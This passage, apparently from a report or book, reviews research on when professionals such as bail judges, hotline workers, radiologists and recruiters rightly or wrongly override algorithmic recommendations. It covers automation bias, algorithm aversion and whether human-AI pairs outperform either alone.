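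Judges differ in how many of the defendants scoring below a given cut-off they release. One might release 85%, another 92% and a third nearly all. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against that judge's release rate, then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's height there is an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off went free. Repeating this for a range of cut-offs gave them M(tool) at every release rate they needed. They barely had to extend the line for low-risk defendants, because at least one judge usually released all of them.

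Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better, and they report the same figures in the version of their paper that the Review of Economic Studies published in 2025. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points.

These are shares of judges, not of overrides. A judge in the 90% will have made some good overrides, but the bad ones outweighed them. The researchers also estimated that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. That figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, but another comparison supports it. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. If both figures are right, the people kept in jail were on average less risky than the people released.

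The estimates depend on extending the line correctly. As a check, Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and calculated best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the second half, so luck does not explain the differences between them.

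### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overruled the tool about as often as the others. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Nothing else in a judge's background, including experience, gender, race, political affiliation and having a law degree, detectably helped to predict who would be in it.

The boundary between the groups is rough, because Angelova and colleagues counted a judge as better than the tool unless they were at least 90% sure that the judge did worse. Even so, the better group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the tool's, while the other group's was 3.5 points higher.

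The better judges and the others gave similar weight to the facts the tool used. The researchers then trained a model for each group to imitate its decisions from those facts alone. The better judges did better than their model, while the others did worse than theirs. The difference most likely came from how the judges used private information, because the models already reflected how they used the recorded facts.

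In this court, private information came mostly from a written report. Judges generally decided before the hearing, which took less than five minutes, and the defendant appeared by video from jail. The report included facts that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address, the details of the charge and warnings from the official who prepared the case. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They also gave too little weight to the official's warnings, which did predict it.

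The weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money for release, even though the report had no information on what the defendant could afford. The better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems. In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

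The researchers also looked at what happened after a judge heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime. Such a case reveals almost nothing about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Yet the weaker judges cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. A shocking case is vivid and recent, so a judge can easily mistake it for a good reason to overrule the tool.

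### A fault at a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, human judgement did better. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

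Some of the scores were wrong because the software sometimes returned zeros in place of the real figures when it looked up a family's records. Most of the wrong scores were too low, since a family with a long history could appear to have none. The workers did not know about the fault, but they could open the correct records themselves. The county fixed it in February 2019. Showing workers false scores on purpose would have been unethical, so the fault provided evidence that an experiment could not.

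De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with those the tool should have shown. Workers investigated 66% of all cases flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They did even better when scores were too low. Among cases shown with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and only about 30% of the rest. The later investigations supported these choices. More than half of the investigated cases with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

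In a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied 23,626 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. They used a regression that allowed for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker, and confirmed that workers caught scores that were too low. The odds of investigation were about 1.7 times as high for these cases as for correctly scored cases with the same true score. Once investigated, these cases were also more likely to lead to services or a reopened case.

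The results of the second analysis were less favourable for mistaken flags. Workers seemed more likely to investigate these cases than similar cases without a flag, which may reflect automation bias. However, there were only 41 such cases, and the result was not statistically significant by the researchers' standard.

This result and the earlier figures of 57% and 66% can both be true if the workers corrected part of the error but not all of it. The first analysis compared mistaken flags with all flags and found that workers followed the mistaken ones less often. The second compared mistaken flags with no flag and suggested that a mistaken flag still had some influence.

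The fault also affected some kinds of family more than others, and the cases with understated scores were riskier on average than correctly scored cases with the same true score. The workers may therefore have responded to signs of danger that would have worried them whatever score they saw, without detecting an error in the score. Their decisions are still good evidence that they were not following the score blindly.

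The workers' judgement also reduced a racial gap. After the tool was introduced, they investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. If the county had automatically investigated the same number of reports, starting with the highest scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the tool more closely for one group than for the other. The gap was smaller because workers also relied on factors other than the score.

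### Does experience help?

Many of the hotline's workers had learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would be as good at correcting it. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) divided 76 workers at the same hotline into senior workers, who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool and 300 after it; junior workers, who had started later; and temporary staff.

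The junior workers followed the score a little more closely than the senior workers did. With other facts about the case held equal, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points for senior workers and 1.1 for junior workers. Moving from a score of 1 to 20 therefore raised it by about 15 percentage points for senior workers and 21 for junior workers. Senior workers investigated more cases at almost every score, possibly because supervisors gave them harder ones.

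But experience made no detectable difference to how workers handled wrong scores. Among cases without a mandatory flag, investigation rates were higher when the score was understated, by 14 percentage points for senior workers, 15 for junior workers and 14 for temporary staff. So workers did not need to have worked without the tool to be able to correct such scores, at least in the first few years. Cheng and Chouldechova did not measure whether workers' decisions were right, so their results cannot show which group protected children better.

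Experience did not distinguish the better bail judges either. One plausible reason is that bail judges get little feedback. A released defendant who is arrested again usually appears before someone else, and a judge never finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved. A judge may therefore spend ten years making bail decisions without learning which ones were mistakes.

### What counts as being right

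All these studies judge overrides by an outcome that the professional may not have been aiming for. A recruiting manager might pass over an applicant who would stay for a year and choose one who would do excellent work for six months. Hoffman and colleagues checked this at the firms that recorded output per hour, which accounted for about a quarter of the workers hired. They found no evidence that managers who made more exceptions got more productive workers. Output per hour is a good measure for people who do one repetitive task on their own, but it would miss much of what matters in hiring a nurse or a teacher.

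Bail is an unusually clear case because the law gives the judge a single aim. Still, some judges may care more about violence than about missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed dates, new arrests and new violent arrests, and found similar patterns. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. The less accurate judges were not, on average, giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to treat white and non-white defendants with the same risk more equally.

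The bail study leaves out harm to the defendant. Suppose a judge releases a mother because nobody else can look after her children, and she later misses a hearing. The study counts this as a mistake, and under this city's law it may be one. But a social worker or an employment adviser is often supposed to consider the children. Angelova and colleagues make a similar point about sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims but the tool predicts only some of them. In such work, a professional can do worse than the tool on the tool's measure and still make the better decision. The professional should be able to name the other aim, because otherwise nobody can tell whether they had a different priority or predicted poorly.

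The hotline's measure, whether a family receives services, reflects a decision by the child-welfare agency and does not directly record harm. It is also known only for the families that workers chose to investigate. If workers chose not to investigate a dangerous case and nobody reported the family again, the mistake would not appear in the data.

None of the studies covers an override like the one the 54-year-old former cleaner's adviser may make, which depends on whether a digital skills course is the right kind of help. Overrides in hiring and bail instead change who gets the job or goes free. To judge an override of the course recommendation, researchers would need to estimate how much the course helps. A randomised trial could provide that estimate for a group of clients, and researchers have used a randomised trial to test bail recommendations.

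### When overrides helped

In the bail study, the tool was working as intended, and a professional could beat it only by knowing something relevant that it left out. At the hotline, the tool was using false information, and the workers could see the correct information. This difference explains much of why the results look so different. The hotline workers' success in overruling faulty scores does not show that they would improve on correct ones.

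Hotline workers also had more information than the bail judges. They heard the call, could search the family's records and spent about 25 to 35 minutes on a report, while the judges had a written summary and a brief video appearance. The hotline's tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of reasons might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have led workers not to open the records at all.

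The better and weaker judges all received the same kind of report, so access to information is not enough by itself. The better judges used the facts that bore on the defendant's risk and were less easily influenced by the rest. Evidence from medicine is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat. In another, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more.

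Overrides are less likely to help when the tool is better. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the court's points system with a more sophisticated model using the same facts, the share of judges who did worse than the tool rose from 90% to 95%. A tool that also used the written warnings might have reduced the better judges' advantage. But a more sophisticated model would not have prevented the fault at the hotline, because it would have received the same false zeros.

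If the former cleaner shows her adviser a signed contract for a job that starts next month, that is close to a broken-leg case. The adviser can verify the contract, it bears directly on whether she will be in work within six months, and the 30% on the screen does not reflect it. The case for overruling the tool is much weaker if the adviser merely feels that she lacks drive, or has just seen another client of her age abandon a course. Her difficulty with reading falls in between. It counts against the course, but it may not change her chance of finding work by much, because some past clients with records like hers probably had the same difficulty.

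## Why do professionals accept recommendations that are wrong?

Many of the bail judges and recruiting managers did worse because they overruled their tools too readily. Professionals can also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, and rely on a tool when they have good reason not to. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes the two errors this leads to. People may act on wrong advice without checking it against other information (an error of commission) or fail to act because the tool gave no warning (an error of omission).

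If the adviser sees the 54-year-old former cleaner struggle to read a simple form but still books her on the digital skills course because the system recommends it, that is an error of commission. If a client in the green group mentions that he is about to lose his home and the adviser ends the meeting early because green clients are supposed to manage by themselves, that is an error of omission. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) warns of both errors in psychological practice, although the evidence he cites for them comes mainly from medicine.

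Errors of omission are harder to notice because the screen shows nothing to disagree with. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten people who read breast scans for Britain's National Health Service. They examined 60 cases with and without AI. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% alone but only 39% with the AI. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so these figures do not show how often readers miss cancers in routine screening. But they suggest that readers treated the lack of a warning as a sign that a scan was normal.

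Professionals can accept wrong recommendations without being biased. If a tool is right in 80% of cases and a professional cannot tell which cases it gets wrong, she may do best to follow it every time, including when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation is automation bias only if she had evidence against it, or could easily have got some, and gave that evidence too little weight. Some medical researchers therefore ask people to decide first alone and then with the tool, and count how often wrong advice makes someone abandon a correct answer.

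### Shortlists from a biased tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a hiring tool that favours one race. They recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and got usable data from 528. Participants did not have to work in recruitment. When asked about their experience of hiring and managing staff, 39% said they had a little, which was the most common answer.

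In each of four rounds, participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. The 16 occupations ranged from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the version of the experiment. The researchers matched these four for quality and signalled their race through their names and the associations they belonged to. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other.

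Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other three, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had set these themselves to control how biased they were. For moderate bias, the researchers copied the rates at which three real language models had preferred white candidates, or reversed those rates. For severe bias, they recommended qualified candidates from only one group.

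The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favoured white candidates for the better-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | Simulated AI | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
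| Severely biased towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without recommendations, participants treated white and non-white candidates almost equally. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices were about as biased as the AI's. They resisted severe bias slightly, but still followed it about 90% of the time. For low-paid jobs, they favoured white candidates 85% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 14% of the time when it recommended only non-white ones. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor.

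This experiment is a weak test of whether recruiters ignore contrary evidence, because the CVs contained none. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so participants who followed the AI did not choose worse people. Participants also had no firm to answer to and no new colleague to work with afterwards. The experiment is better evidence that a human check does not necessarily remove a tool's bias. Each shortlist could look reasonable, and the bias was visible only across many of them. Real recruiters also choose between people of similar merit, and they may not see enough of the tool's recommendations together to notice a pattern. Professional recruiters might behave differently, although participants' hiring experience made no detectable difference.

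The researchers randomly assigned participants to take an implicit association test either before or after choosing candidates. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly someone associates a racial group with, in this case, high or low status. According to the University of Washington, bias dropped by 13% when participants took the test first. The paper's results are weaker than this suggests. Taking the test first changed how differently participants treated high-paid and low-paid jobs, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. The effect also did not clearly depend on what the AI recommended, so it is not evidence that the test helped people resist a biased tool.

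### Wrong advice in medicine

Medical researchers have done more of these experiments, usually with trained professionals. Sánchez considers a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

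The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the most experienced. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

The AI was simulated here too, and the readings had no consequences for patients. Sánchez points out that the AI's 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. It is hard to say whether this exaggerated the effect, because frequent errors also give readers more chances to notice that a tool is unreliable.

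A randomised trial in 2025 tested advice from a language model, which is closer to what a social worker or teacher might use. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% looked, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

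Other doctors, who did not know each participant's group, graded the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with faulty advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If these averages cover all six cases, the difference on the three cases with faulty advice was probably about twice the overall difference.

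Wrong advice still affected the doctors after the course, but as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without it.

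Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, studied 20 trainee radiologists. Each read 15 fictional breast-imaging cases along with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or another scan in a few months. Early-stage trainees made the right recommendation in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. When the patient had cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% with a right estimate to 48% with a wrong one. Wrong estimates barely affected advanced trainees, who had all completed a placement in breast radiology. Their accuracy was 90.7% when the estimate was right and 89.3% when it was wrong.

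The advanced trainees could tell which estimates were wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence was 5 in correct estimates and 1 in wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for early-stage trainees. But advanced training may have helped so much partly because the cases were written descriptions. A trainee who knows which action follows from a described finding can spot bad advice quickly, while the radiologists in the 2023 study first had to interpret an ambiguous image. At the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where workers resisted many wrong scores, senior staff were no better at resisting them than junior staff.

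Participants in the mammogram and eye-tracking studies read images, and the doctors and trainees in the other experiments worked from written cases. None of them talked to a patient, whereas a social worker's client can point out a mistake in the record. But a radiologist often learns from a biopsy within days whether they were right, while a social worker may never find out what would have happened to a family under a different decision. The medical studies show that a tool can mislead trained professionals, but their percentages don't measure how often this happens in social work or employment advice.

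### When is a recommendation worth checking?

The proposed causes of automation bias are easier to compare if we think of checking as something with a price. As a rough rule, a professional has a reason to check a recommendation when

p × L > k.

Here p is how likely the professional thinks it is that the tool is wrong, L is what the professional expects to lose if a mistake goes through, and k is the time and effort needed to check. This is a simplification, because people rarely calculate these quantities and much of automation bias comes from inattention. But it shows how quite different circumstances can have the same result.

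The simplest cause is that accepting a finished answer takes less effort than working one out. Romeo and Conti describe a general human tendency to minimise mental effort, and they report earlier findings that people defer to a tool more when its output is harder to verify. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI has helped doctors more with finding growths in the bowel than with making complex diagnoses, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. A doctor can check a flagged spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

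In the former cleaner's case, the adviser can find out in a few minutes whether a digital skills course suits her by asking her to read a page of the course material. But the adviser has no practical way of checking the 30% on the same screen, because that would require knowing what happened to hundreds of people with similar records.

Professionals are less likely to catch a wrong recommendation when the tool's earlier advice was correct. Romeo and Conti name reliability as the strongest influence on trust, and note the paradox that a more accurate tool can make automation bias more likely. Suppose a tool is wrong in one case out of 50. An adviser who checks every case will usually find no error, and she may have stopped checking by the time one comes. Users of a more accurate tool may therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes, although it makes fewer of them.

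A visible failure, especially the first, can quickly reduce this trust, but many failures are not visible to the person using the tool. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out either figure. An employment adviser whose clients move on after a few meetings has even less evidence of whether a tool's recommendations were right.

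Time pressure raises k, because time spent checking can't be spent on something else. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They had a time limit for half of the images.

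The AI improved their estimates overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice from the AI, which is similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. This did not happen more often under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Researchers can measure how far advice moves a numerical estimate with a quantity called the weight of advice:

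weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (tool's estimate − first estimate).

If an adviser gives a client a 60% chance of finding work, then sees the tool's estimate of 30% and settles on 45%, she has moved halfway towards the tool. Her weight of advice is (45 − 60) / (30 − 60) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the tool and 1 if she had adopted its figure. Moving halfway is generally sensible if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, so a large shift towards a tool is not by itself a sign of bias.

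Using a related method, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced the experts' final estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did. The AI's influence was greater under time pressure. Other research on time pressure is mixed, and some studies found that people relied on automation less when time was short. The overloaded Greek counsellors may check less than they would with fewer clients, but an experiment on tissue images cannot show that.

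Professionals may also follow a tool because it seems authoritative. A number from a computer may look more objective than a colleague's opinion, and a chatbot's fluent answer may sound more certain than it should. However, Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled doctors to a similar extent whether they were told it came from an AI or from a human expert. This suggests that they were deferring to expert advice in general rather than to computers in particular. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

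### Protection from blame

A recommendation can also carry the authority of the institution that provides it, such as an employer or a legislature. This affects L, because professionals can expect less criticism for a mistake if they followed their institution's recommendation. The best evidence comes from real decisions about people. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studies bail in Kentucky, where judges started to receive recommendations based on a risk score they already had.

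Court officials in Kentucky calculated each defendant's score from a checklist and told the judge by phone whether the risk of misconduct was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new state law began recommending that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Officials calculated the scores as before. Judges could overrule the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

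Albright examined about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. In simplified notation, the estimated effect of the recommendation was

effect = (A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂),

where B and A are the shares of defendants who did not have to pay for release before and after the law. The subscript 1 stands for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and 2 for high-risk defendants. Subtracting the change among high-risk defendants removes the effect of anything that influenced all bail decisions equally, such as overcrowded jails.

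The recommendation increased release without payment by 10 to 15 percentage points among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the law. For defendants just below the line, the recommendation made release without payment about 50% more common.

The judges already knew the risk level, so if they had used the recommendation only as information about risk, it should have changed nothing. Albright argues that it changed how much blame they expected. A judge who releases someone without requiring money faces an expected harm of p × c, where p is now the chance of misconduct and c is the damage to the judge's reputation if it happens. The judge compares this with the downsides of being strict, which include the expense of jailing people.

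As an invented example, suppose the chance p that release goes badly is 20%, the judge's penalty c if it does is 10, and the judge's penalty for being strict is 1.5. The expected penalty for release is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the judge requires money bail. Once the law recommends release, the judge can say that the legislature wanted it, and c might fall to 6. The expected penalty is then 1.2, so the judge releases the defendant, even though p is still 20%.

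Overruling a recommendation can attract more blame than making the same decision without one. Albright quotes a school therapist on how difficult it would be to let someone go after a tool had rated them high-risk. A social worker who overrules a high score and leaves a family alone may fear for her job if a child is later hurt. If she follows a low score and the same thing happens, she can use the score to defend her decision. Fear of blame could therefore lead her to investigate families who don't need it, and to miss some who do.

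Albright did not measure blame directly, and the law may have affected judges in other ways. It set out what the legislature considered an acceptable risk, and judges may have felt obliged to respect that. Giving a reason for an override was also slightly more work than agreeing. The study does show that a recommendation can change decisions without giving the professional any new information about the client's risk. It does not show that the recommendations were wrong, but a bad recommendation could change decisions just as easily.

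The judges often departed from the recommendation. The law recommended release without payment for 90% of defendants. Only 32% had received it before, and the rate rose only part of the way to 90%. Judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to change their decisions, so the recommendation widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Albright suggests that judges in these areas may have expected less political protection from following the recommendation.

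### Rejecting advice that is right

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a tool's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The same profession can show both this and the tendency to accept wrong advice described above. The bail judges who did worse than their court's tool are one example of aversion. Rosbach and colleagues also cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, when 50% would generally be sensible.

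Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access to it evidently missed most of the benefit, but the trial did not establish why. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, or asked the wrong questions and never seen the best suggestions.

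Professionals may also accept advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. Romeo and Conti cite research suggesting that people who are confident in their own judgement but know little about how AI works can rely too much on a tool that agrees with them and too little on one that could correct them. An adviser who thinks that cleaners in their fifties rarely find work might accept the former cleaner's 30% without question, but look for reasons to dismiss a score of 70%. The tool would then leave her decisions unchanged but make her more confident in them. Seen on its own, the first response might look like automation bias, and the second like algorithm aversion.

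Experience can help people resist wrong advice, but it can also lead them to ignore good advice. In the pathology study, experts with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, although its advice improved performance overall. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues warn that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct alert because they have already made up their minds. They did not find this among the advanced trainees in their study, who were very confident in the correct estimates.

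Telling professionals to be more sceptical may not improve their decisions. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations between two options, and 80 are right. An adviser rejects eight of the 20 wrong ones, catching 40% of the tool's mistakes, but she also rejects eight of the 80 right ones. She makes 80 correct decisions, the same as if she had accepted every recommendation. If she becomes more suspicious and rejects 16 of each, she still makes 80 correct decisions, and the only difference is which clients get the wrong ones.

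## Do a professional and a tool decide better together than either alone?

Suppose the adviser in the last example would have made 70 correct decisions out of 100 without the tool. With it she makes 80, so the tool has helped her. But the tool alone would also have been right 80 times, so she has added nothing to its accuracy.

These are two different comparisons. If H is the accuracy of the human alone, T that of the tool alone and HT that of the two together, the tool improves on the human alone when

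HT > H.

Complementarity is more demanding, because the pair has to do better than the better of the two alone:

HT > max(H, T).

It is enough to show that a professional with a tool decides better than a professional alone where a human has to make the decision for legal or ethical reasons, since the tool alone is then not an option. Whether the two together also decide better than the tool alone matters when an organisation defends human involvement by claiming that the combination is the most accurate option.

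### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for experiments that measured the accuracy of people alone, AI alone, and both together. Their initial search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments tested several versions of a task or tool, so there were 370 separate results.

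The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every result into a common measure called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If it is 10 points on some test, a g of 0.5 means that the pair scored 5 points higher.

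The pairs did better than humans alone (g = 0.64), so the tools usually helped. But the pairs did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the test just described, they would score 6.4 points above the humans but 2.3 points below the better of the two. An organisation that cared only about the performance the researchers measured would, on average, have done better to use just the human or just the AI, whichever performed better alone.

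However, the pairs beat both the human and the AI only when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pairs did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same experimental design for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

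If the human always picks either their own answer or the tool's, the pair can be right only when at least one of them is:

HT ≤ 1 − Pr(both wrong).

Complementarity therefore requires the person and the tool to make different mistakes. If their mistakes in the bird task were independent, both would be wrong in about 5% of cases (0.19 × 0.27), and always choosing the better answer would give 95% accuracy. The 90% that people achieved is impressive by this standard. For hotel reviews, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 88%, but people reached only 69% because they could not reliably tell which of the two was right, even though at least one usually was.

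Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this, but it is plausible because the human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

The results also depended on the type of task. The value of g was −0.27 for decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The figure for creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because creating something combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can do well, whereas in most of the decision experiments the human and the AI each made the whole decision. A social worker might therefore gain more from a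 tool that fills in the standard parts of a court report than from one that recommends whether to investigate a family.

The results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers could explain only part of the variation. The experiments also used older systems, so the averages are a poor guide to what a professional can achieve with a current language model. The finding that human involvement reduced accuracy when the AI alone was better than the person alone may be more durable. If tools improve and people's unaided judgement doesn't, the AI alone will be better in more cases.

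### Learning when to trust the tool

People can hardly learn when a tool is unreliable if nobody tells them which of its answers were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, first posted in December 2025, and found that participants usually had no chance to learn. A typical study had a single session with about 30 cases, no practice and no information about the correct answers. Only ten studies gave this information in any of their versions.

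On average, pairs did worse than the better of human and AI alone when they had no feedback (g = −0.17), and better when they had it (g = 0.12). The difference was larger in experiments where the AI explained its answers, with a g of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. Vaccaro and colleagues had found no average effect of explanations, possibly because they combined these two opposite effects. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but someone who regularly sees the outcomes may learn which explanations to distrust.

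The evidence for this is still weak. Both positive figures have margins of error that include zero, and only 24 of the 370 results came from experiments with both explanations and feedback. None of the studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

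Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. After six months, an employment service can tell its advisers which clients found jobs, but not what would have happened if the clients had taken a different course. Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning, so feedback can be expected to help less in social work.

### A randomised trial in a bail court

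Most of these experiments took place outside working institutions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with real defendants in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge either releases the defendant on a signed promise to return or requires cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts, including the defendant's age and criminal history, to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other information and recommends one of the two options.

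The researchers calculated a recommendation in every case but randomly chose which ones the judge saw. They analysed 1,891 first arrests, using a measure that combines the two kinds of mistake:

loss = FN + ℓ × FP.

FN is the share of all defendants whom the judge releases on a signature and who then commit a new crime. FP is the share of all defendants who must post cash bail although they would not have committed a new crime if released on a signature. The number ℓ is how bad the second mistake is compared with the first.

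Nobody can count unnecessary demands for bail (FP) directly, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate how the recommendation changes their number. Both groups of cases should contain about the same share of defendants who would commit no new crime if released on a signature. If judges who see the recommendation release 20 more of these defendants on a signature per 1,000 cases, they must have made 20 fewer unnecessary demands for bail.

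The recommendations did not significantly change the judges' accuracy, and they changed few decisions. According to counts in the paper's 2024 preprint, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, judges disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of cases when they could not see it and 25% when they could. The judges required cash bail in about 25% of cases either way.

The researchers estimated how the tool would have performed alone by working out the best and worst results consistent with the data. The tool would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did, without significantly reducing the other mistake, releasing someone who then committed a new crime. The judges were clearly preferable when an unnecessary demand for bail counted at least 1.78 times as heavily as such a release. At lower weights the comparison was inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly preferable at any weight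 tested.

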